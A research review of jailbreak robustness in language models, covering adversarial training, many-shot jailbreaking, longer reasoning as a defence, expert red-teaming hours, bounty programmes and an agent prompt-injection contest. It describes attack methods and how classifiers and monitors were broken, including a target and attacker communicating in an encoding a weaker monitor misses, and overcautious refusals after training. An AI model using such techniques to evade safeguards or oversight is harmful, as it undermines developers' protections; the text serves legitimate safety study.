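The Institute bases its claim that investment is what makes models resistant on its experience of testing companies' safeguards. Its graph, with an R² of 0.097, does not show this by itself because it has no measure of investment. The Institute also explains why a target's capability can sometimes help the attacker. If the target understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not, the attacker and target can communicate without the monitor noticing.

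More recent results fit the Institute's view. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a range of harmful requests. It found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, the number found with expert guidance fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A general increase in capability should reduce the number in every area, so the drop in biology more likely came from work specific to that area.

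### Automated attackers compared with experts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that human experts still routinely found attacks where automated methods had failed. At least one of the more than 500 participants in their contest succeeded in each scenario, which is a demanding standard for a program to match. Their automated search also succeeded more than 95% of the time against two of the defences that the contestants attacked. They report the contestants' results against those two defences as counts of successful attacks (265 and 178), which can't be compared with a success rate.

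Reasoning models were already effective attackers by then. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to plan their own attacks and jailbreak nine targets through conversation. The reported overall success rate was 97.14% on 70 requests. That matches 68 out of 70, so the figure may count a request as a success if any of the 36 attacker-target pairs succeeded. If so, it is weak evidence of how often one attacker would succeed against one target. The study also had no human attackers for comparison.

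In the most direct comparison with people, from July 2026, GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than human contestants had. The scenarios came from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Wallace and colleagues also gave them to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. When it could try attacks on the target first, it did better, but not as well as GPT-Red.

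Automated attackers have therefore caught up with skilled people on at least one kind of task, in which the scenario, the goal and the place for the attack are fixed in advance. The comparison may favour the automated attackers, though. The contest's benchmark includes attacks that people wrote for 13 targets, and if the comparison used that mixture, many of the human attacks were not designed for GPT-5.1. During training, GPT-Red also often saw the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, which contestants could not see. The comparison also did not test the ability to choose what to attack, which is part of real red teaming.

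An attacker that outperforms people can still fail against a newer target. In the same kind of scenario, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Other current models still fail under automated attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers the same tests as Franco's study, counted 1,315 confirmed harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, with no human expert guiding the attacks.

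Human expertise can also direct an automated search. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared a random search for universal jailbreaks with one in which experts guided how methods were combined. Neither search found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show whether expert guidance helps against the best-defended models.

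## Whether safety training reduces attack success by a predictable amount

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. A developer can usefully forecast how much another round of training will lower that rate only if attack success falls steadily as training increases, the gain lasts when attackers try harder, and it carries over to attacks that the training did not include. There is good evidence that success falls steadily for attacks the training included, but the evidence that the gain lasts or carries over is much more mixed.

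### Repeated rounds of adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it, on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers from their study of model size. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 correctly labelled examples, drawing up to 800 from the pool and the rest from ordinary data. When drawing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and those that the model handled worst. A model soon resists an attack of fixed strength, so they raised the number of search steps in their main attack, GCG, from 8 to 64 during training.

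On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so the classifiers did not become more resistant by getting worse at their task.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. But models of all sizes improved at similar rates, and the larger ones kept whatever advantage they started with. Each round also takes more compute on a larger model, because both the training and the search for new attacks run text through all of its parameters. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so a round takes roughly 1,500 times as much compute, which far outweighs the compute saved by needing fewer rounds.

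There is less evidence of this kind for chat models. *LoX* (2025) gave models different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them on maths problems, since later training can weaken a model's refusals. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time on the model trained with 22,500 safety examples and 15% on the one trained with 65,600. Almost tripling the safety data cut attack success by about half. But this test measures how well safety training survives further training, which may differ from how well the model resists a clever prompt.

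More examples of the same attacks can also add very little. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) varied the number of jailbreak examples used for training. In most settings, a quarter to a half of the available examples gave about the same resistance as the full set. This is compatible with the steady progress that Howe and colleagues saw, because they made new attacks against the improved model in every round. Wallace and colleagues say that models quickly overfit to a fixed collection of attacks, learning those particular attacks while staying vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

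### When later training undoes earlier gains

Developers train a chat model in several stages, and only some of that training concerns safety. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Tulu 3, a family of open models with 8 billion parameters, after each of its stages:

- The base model has had no training as an assistant.
- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example responses.
- Preference training shows it pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one.
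- The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems.

The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Final reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

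All three attacks were least effective after supervised fine-tuning and became more effective at both later stages. The change was largest for templates, the attack that uses the least compute. After supervised fine-tuning, templates needed an average of 52.4 trillion FLOP per request to succeed on half of the requests, compared with 25.7 trillion after the last stage. The model's size stayed the same, so this drop can't come from queries taking less compute, as it could in a comparison of model sizes.

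The researchers suggest that the model overfitted during preference training to a fixed set of comparisons that included few attacks, and that the final stage's pass-or-fail rewards did less to reinforce careful refusals. They did not test either explanation, but the developers of Tulu 3 had also noticed that safety declined after these stages.

These results show that a developer can't predict attack success on the finished model by adding up the gains from each training stage. A forecast based on the model after supervised fine-tuning would have underestimated the success rate of template attacks on the finished model by 40 percentage points. The results don't show that more safety training makes a model less safe, because the last stage mainly rewards correct answers, and a model that learns to try harder at every task may also try harder at harmful ones.

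### Delaying an attack or stopping it

Even when safety training clearly helps, it may only slow an attacker down. The best-known evidence is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which studied an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The attacker's effort here is the number of examples in one prompt, not the number of attempts. Against Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

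For one harmful response, they fitted the average negative log-probability with a power law in the number of examples, n:

−log(probability) = C n^(−α) + K

When K is zero, this has the same form as the power law for repeated attempts, with log C as the intercept and α as the exponent. A defence can raise C, lower α, or both. The table uses an invented case to show the difference in how many examples an attacker needs to reach a probability of 37%, where the negative log-probability equals 1.

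| Defence | C | α | Probability with one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 100 |
| Doubles C | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0000002% | 400 |
| Halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| Reduces α to zero | 10 | 0 | 0.005% | No number is enough |

Doubling C makes the model look about 22,000 times safer in a test with one example, but an attacker needs only four times as many examples to get past it. Halving α makes no difference in that test, but it means the attacker needs 100 times as many. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose to double C, even though halving α protects better against long prompts.

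Anil and colleagues measured the constants C and α while Anthropic's models went through ordinary safety training. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning raised C, but neither lowered α. They then trained models to give harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. C rose again, and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt had the same result, even when such prompts made up half of the training mixture. They concluded that scaling up this training alone would not protect a model against prompts of every length.

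A higher C can still help, because prompts have a maximum length and an attack fails if it needs more examples than will fit. But Anil and colleagues note that the longest prompts models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. An attacker can also combine the examples with another jailbreak that lowers C again.

They suspected that α would be hard to change because it describes a useful ability, learning from examples in the prompt. Models learn harmless tasks this way according to similar power laws, so training that stopped a model from learning bad behaviour from examples might also stop it from learning anything else from them.

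A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), one of whom had worked on the original study, did change the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, which included both attacks with harmless endings and ordinary chat. On three of their four test sets, adding more harmful examples to the prompt no longer made a harmful response more likely. On the fourth, the likelihood still rose, but more slowly. The fine-tuned model almost never gave an inappropriate response, even to the longest prompts tested. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn harmless tasks from examples.

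The two studies may conflict because only one of them trained on prompts as long as those it tested. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on up to 30, so many of their test prompts were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested on up to 48. Their line may be flat only over the range the training covered. On the test set where a slope remained, they estimate that jailbreaks would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. A prompt of that length would fit in Llama 3.1, which Meta designed to accept 128,000 tokens, although they call it four times what the model can accept.

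For a different attack, training on short versions does seem to help against long ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studied attacks that add an optimised string to the request. It proves, for a simplified model, that training on strings whose length is proportional to √M is enough to defend against strings of length M. In tests on real language models, attack success rose with the ratio

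√(length of the string in the attack) / (length of the string in training)

A model trained on 20-token strings and attacked with a 400-token string has a ratio of 1. If the attacker quadruples the length to 1,600 tokens, the developer can restore the ratio by doubling the training length to 40 tokens. Few other results let a developer calculate how much more training a stronger attack calls for. The ratio doesn't give the success rate itself, which depends on the model and the attack.

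Nobody has run an equally clear test for repeated attempts. When Hughes and colleagues tried each request thousands of times, the exponents were similar for many models and the intercepts varied widely. We would expect this pattern if safety training mostly changed the intercept, but their models differed in many other ways.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues compared the two sides directly. For each adversarially trained Pythia model, they estimated how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the computing that had gone into adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the points for each model size lie roughly along a line. With slope s,

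attack computing needed = k × (defence computing)^s

where k is a constant. If s is 1, doubling the defence budget forces the attacker to double too, and success stays at 2%. If s is below 1, the attacker can keep up by spending proportionally less.

Suppose the slope s is 0.5. If a developer spends 100 times as much on adversarial training, an attacker must spend 10 times as much to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also spends 100 times as much is spending 10 times what that rate requires, and will succeed more often than before. In the spam detection experiments, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their spending. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

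The slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. Howe and colleagues counted the compute an attacker uses on one email, but the compute a developer uses over the whole course of training. That training helps against every later attack, while each attacker has to use more compute for each new target text. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't mean that defending isn't worthwhile, or that attackers have enough compute to keep up.

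Howe and colleagues think larger models might eventually reverse the attacker's advantage. For the same amount of compute used on defence, larger models took more compute to attack. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than the training that protects it.

Some of this shift could arise because each step takes more compute on a larger model, at least when the plot measures both attack and defence in FLOP. Suppose a model is ten times larger than another but needs just as many rounds of training and just as many attack steps. With the same defence compute, the developer can run only a tenth as many rounds of training. If s is 0.5, the attacker then needs about a third as many steps, but each step takes ten times as much compute, so the attack takes about three times as much compute overall. The line therefore moves up even though the larger model is no harder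 to break for a given number of training rounds.

The projection also extrapolates a trend from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. Producing training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues note that the slope might improve for the defender with methods that use less compute by disturbing the model's internal state instead of searching for text.

### Attacks that were not in the training

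Developers rarely know which attacks their models will face, so Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them against another. Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on random strings, which are a weaker attack than GCG, helped much less against GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones.

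Training failed most clearly when the researchers moved the string. All the training attacks put it at the end of the text. When it was nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, a position any attacker might try, training gave no model reliable protection. The attack method was the same in every case, so the models had apparently learned something about where attacks appear.

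Safety training can make a model more resistant to some attacks but more vulnerable to others. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had additional reinforcement learning for safety. With the additional training, the success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for PAIR and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG. The researchers point out that the safety training used attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings that look like nonsense. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

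The benefit of safety training also varied with the amount of computing the attacker used and the kind of harm. With little computing, PAIR succeeded more often against the safety-trained model than against the original. The safety-trained model did better only when PAIR used more computing. Under the template attack, safety training greatly increased the computing needed to elicit harassment. For cybercrime and illegal activities, however, attackers got more successes per unit of computing from the safety-trained model than from the original. The researchers suspect that the training data covered some harms much more thoroughly than others.

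Real attackers choose their methods after seeing the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that a dozen published defences were far weaker against attackers who adapted to them than in their original tests.

Recent work tries to close this gap by training against an attacker that also adapts. *CHASE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model without starting templates, then trained a target on its attacks. The target's resistance carried over to other attacks better than resistance learned from fixed templates. But the target also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. In a test of overcaution, it answered more than 60% of the factual requests but refused more than 70% of those that used figurative language, concerned the privacy of fictional characters, or described a game or story. Many jailbreaks use fiction, so part of the target's resistance may come from refusing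 anything that resembles fiction.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this drawback when they trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, a rule about whose instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, a company's instructions to its chatbot outrank a user's attempt to override them. During training, an attacking model had a limited number of tries to make the current version of the target break the rule, and could revise its attack after each one. A short program graded every response, which gave the target fewer chances to earn rewards by exploiting a judge's mistakes. The researchers also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

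After training, the model resisted human red teamers who adapted to it in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%, which cut failures by about two-thirds. The average across 16 tests, including attacks and tasks that were not in the training, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Science and maths scores hardly changed, and neither did overcaution on an outside test. Users' preference for the model's responses fell slightly. The model did not improve at handling conflicts between the system's instructions and the developer's.

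This is good evidence that adversarial training can carry over to new attacks, but weaker evidence that it reduces attack success by a predictable amount, because Guo and colleagues compared a model only before and after training. Predicting the reduction would require repeating the test at several amounts of training, with attackers who start over against each version.

OpenAI has since scaled up the approach. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and they call this the largest documented safety training run. They trained it alongside a varied group of defending models. Each defender was rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which kept the training data useful.

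GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 shows that adversarial training can work very well against the attacker that supplied the training attacks. Adversarial training should look best when tested against that same attacker, as it was with GCG in the classifier experiments. Wallace and colleagues themselves describe robustness as "far from solved".

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Adversarial training requires examples of attacks, and no developer can collect all of them in advance. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried a defence that doesn't need such examples. They let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before responding, without training them on the attacks in the experiment.

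More reasoning worked well against attacks when the rules were clear. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage where the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, some attacks failed because the model couldn't work out the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

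With harmful requests, by contrast, an attacking model allowed up to 25 attempts usually succeeded within a few, no matter how long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the defence. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information on the same subject. The target's rules allowed it to answer these requests, but the judge still counted the answers as successful attacks. Longer reasoning did help against a fixed collection of 35 published jailbreaks.

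Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without being told which level they faced. The middle column shows how often prompts that succeeded at other levels worked at each level.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

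The average number of attempts needed for a successful attack doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest. The three middle levels were about equal, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the table doesn't establish a smooth trend. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the averages would imply a chance of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. The chance of at least one success would then be 61% and 36% after ten attempts, and about 99% or more at both levels after 100, so longer reasoning would delay a persistent attacker but would be unlikely to stop one.

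*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning again helped against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Longer reasoning also helped models avoid revealing secrets contained in their instructions. As in the OpenAI study, it brought no clear gain on harmful requests. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

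Their main objection is that these results count only the final response. Some models also show users their reasoning, where each extra token is another chance for harmful content to appear. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L, the same formula as for repeated attempts. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the response, longer reasoning made the models less safe. One 14-billion-parameter model kept injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time at the lowest reasoning limit but less than 20% at the highest. For harmful requests, safety fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

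The risk from visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked as soon as it appears in the reasoning, but a model can mention an injected instruction there without following it. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the problem, though Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that a model with access to tools may act before it finishes reasoning.

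*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning protects a model more when the attack resembles something in its training data, which would explain why it helps some models more than others. In the paper's experiments, extra reasoning consistently helped more when the model was already more robust, and model size did not explain the difference. Even light fine-tuning on attacks could therefore make later reasoning more effective. If this explanation is right, a developer can't predict the benefit of longer reasoning without knowing how well training has prepared the model for the attack.

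## How much expert time it takes to break a model's safeguards

Testers who employ experts often report how many hours a successful attack took, because the number of attempts is a poor measure of a skilled person's effort. Experts learn from each refusal and may spend a day on an idea before sending it to the model. Counting attempts works well for a program that varies a request at random, since one attempt is much like another.

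Hours are also a good measure of the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of requests. Finding one may take days, but using it on another request takes very little time.

A universal jailbreak matters most for harmful projects with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers at ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%, whereas a universal jailbreak would supply nearly all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) uses a similar model and takes the 60% from the best result in its red teaming.

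Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, calls hours of expert time "a pretty rough metric". Hours don't show how skilled the attacker was, what software they used, or how long other people tried without success.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

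Each of the two times comes from a single model. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't name either model or say how many people attacked each one or how much their times varied. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The two times also measure different kinds of work, because the expert used an already public attack on the earlier model but had to invent one for the later model. If nobody had published the first attack, the earlier model would have taken longer to break, even with the same safeguards.

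Davies gives two more comparisons, shown here with the first.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier model) | over 7 hours (later model) |
| One model, different kinds of misuse | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biology) |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

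The tenfold difference between developers makes the 40-fold rise harder to interpret. The Institute doesn't say whether the same company made both models in the first comparison. If different companies made them, part of the rise may reflect a lasting difference between the companies rather than six months of progress.

The comparison within one model is better evidence about the cause, because the model's size and general ability were the same for both kinds of misuse and so can't explain a 30-fold difference. Protection aimed specifically at biology probably explains it, although the Institute notes that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses. That explanation fits the Institute's finding, from contest data, that a model's capability hardly predicts its resistance.

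The Institute credits the progress to extra safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. Sharma and colleagues measured the effects of safety training and monitoring on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a sample of prompts from their red teaming. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a version without safety training and 14% on the ordinary version. Adding a classifier that screens users' messages cut this to 2%, and adding a second that screens the model's responses cut it to 0.5%.

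In this test, the added filters did far more to stop attacks than the model's own training. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of training, because people had written the prompts to get past the filters, often by making the question sound harmless. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is less likely to refuse such a question.

Filters offer little protection to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can switch off the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. The Institute broke the open-weight model in its comparison about as quickly as it broke poorly defended closed models. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

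### The 2025 contest on AI agents

The Institute's times come from a small group of specialists. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a much larger group, the almost 2,000 people who took part in a contest between March 8 and April 6, 2025. They tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants didn't know which one they were attacking. The prizes totaled $171,800.

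Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, an average of roughly 900 each, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about one in 29. They got every model to break its rules at least once in every scenario.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports successes as a share of sessions, which was 12.7% overall. The rate was 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks sent directly in conversation.

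After the contest, the organisers selected 4,700 attacks that had worked and replayed them on 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. These figures leave out the failures that came before each working attack, so an attacker starting from scratch would usually need far more than ten attempts.

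Attackers can reuse someone else's work with little effort. One simple template, with only the harmful task changed, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. A model's size, capability and release date hardly predicted how well it resisted attacks.

The true number of successes is probably somewhat lower than 62,000, because the automated judge counted some attacks that hadn't really worked. The organisers found several such cases by reading a subset of the entries. In one, the goal was to make the agent write French against its instructions, and the participant got it to repeat a French word that closely resembles an English one.

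### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that guard its models. Sharma and colleagues describe the first programme, which set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, which meant sending at least 15 messages and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The programme ran for two months, according to Anthropic's web page *constitutional classifiers*.

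Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The 183 participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

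Anthropic says the red-teaming took more than 3,000 hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, adjusted using the hours some participants reported. Their average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

The defence was also too strict for ordinary use, as it would have refused about 44% of normal traffic on Claude's website. Even so, many of the best reports succeeded by exploiting the automated grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

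In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demo with eight levels. An online summary, *constitutional classifiers*, reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. The system held for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak.

Success in the demo therefore depended on very few people. About 1% of participants passed every level, and only one person (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, so without that person there would have been none. The results of the 2022 experiment depended on far more people, with about 50 of 324 workers making most of the attacks.

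### Whether new failures become rarer

If a defence has only a few weaknesses, testers should find new ones less often the longer they look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with bounty programmes on four successive Anthropic defences. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

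| Defence | Queries | Serious flaws | Flaws per million queries | Flaws covering all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

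The rate of discovery fell by almost three-quarters from the first defence to the last. But this compares different defences, so it doesn't show whether discoveries on any one defence slowed as people kept trying. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and raised the rewards before testing the last two systems.

The numbers of flaws are also small. At the earliest defence's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average. If discoveries were independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The final defence may well be stronger, but one discovery is weak evidence of how much stronger.

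The time successful attackers needed did not rise steadily from one defence to the next. The four attacks that covered all eight questions on the earliest defence took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own estimates. The one such attack on the next defence took 100 hours. Finding the five serious flaws in the third defence took an average of 33 hours each, and finding the single flaw in the final version took 30.

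That last flaw also shows why reports of hours need to specify whose hours they count. The person who found it spent 30 hours, but everyone in the programme together spent about 1,736. That total includes people who failed, so it reflects more how rare success is. Comparing the Institute's 7 hours with Anthropic's 1,736 would therefore be a mistake.

Counting successful attacks can also exaggerate the number of separate weaknesses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks designed with expert guidance. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of five subjects. FAR.AI found the following numbers of universal jailbreaks in July 2026.

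| Target | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Many of the 385 attacks on Grok 4.5 share techniques, so they don't each reveal a separate weakness. The expert-guided attacks did best on the same models and subjects as the random ones. Across ten combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93. FAR.AI concludes that the experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

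A tester could measure whether new kinds of failure are running out by sorting the discoveries into kinds. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next discovery will be of a new kind at the share of discoveries so far that are the only ones of their kind. If five of 20 discoveries are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 25%. The estimate assumes that attackers keep searching in the same way, but Davies says that the Institute's own attacks have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved.

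### The latest times and costs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Institute's red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about 6 hours. This is close to the 7 hours for biology in the earlier comparison and much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for other kinds of misuse. Developers may have extended strong safeguards to cover hacking, but these are single results on different models.

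Hours of manual work also account for less and less of the effort. The Star reports that the same team used a program to send thousands of questions to another model until it gave dangerous instructions. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a fully automated attack had broken Anthropic's classifiers. Only one attack had fully succeeded against them in more than 3,700 hours of earlier human red teaming.

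FAR.AI reports costs in dollars instead of hours. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover use of the models but not the work of building the attack software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting a real attacker's spending.

Even the ranking of subjects by cost can change with the method of estimation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards at $24 for hacking, the model's cheapest subject. A second estimate in the full study discounts near-duplicate attacks and adds the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. By that estimate, hacking costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four subjects in which FAR.AI broke the model. Both methods still rank the models in the same order.

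### What a test that finds nothing shows

The rule of thumb for failed attempts also applies to hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, a test that finds none in H hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/H per hour. Anthropic's first programme had 3,000 hours of testing, so the limit is about one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100 people working ten hours each would together have a 63% chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak.

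The calculation treats every hour as equal, which is unrealistic when so few people succeed, so it may be better to count people. By the same reasoning, if all 183 active participants failed, up to about 1.6% of similar people could still succeed. In the public demo, one person in 339 found a universal jailbreak. If that were the true rate, a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of finding none. The two results could therefore differ even if the defences were equally strong.

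How the hours are divided also matters. The 183 people spent between 3,000 and 4,720 hours in total, an average of 16 to 26 hours each. The universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later programmes took 27 hours or more on average. If one person needs about 30 hours to find one, many people who each stop after 20 hours can add thousands of hours to the total without finding any.

Experts outside a bounty programme may also find jailbreaks that its participants miss. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's third defence, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

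FAR.AI uses the same statistical rule for models that it could not break. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks are. From this, FAR.AI calculates that finding a universal attack would cost at least about $14,200 on average, though a lucky attacker could pay much less.

The $14,200 figure also reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular model. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 in all five subjects as for Grok 4.5 in biology, because FAR.AI found nothing in any of those cases. If FAR.AI had run a larger test and still found nothing, the figure would have been higher for the same safeguards.

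The Grok 4.5 biology result may also reflect errors by FAR.AI's automated judge, which missed 20 of 60 successful biology responses in a human check. If the judge missed a third of the successes in every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The error rate must vary between attacks, since ten met that threshold on Grok 4.3. Missed successes are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, because reviewers found no successes in 200 responses from earlier versions of those models.

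FAR.AI's attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that the latter two models resist this kind of attack better. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including the automated method that the Institute used to break Anthropic's earlier classifiers.
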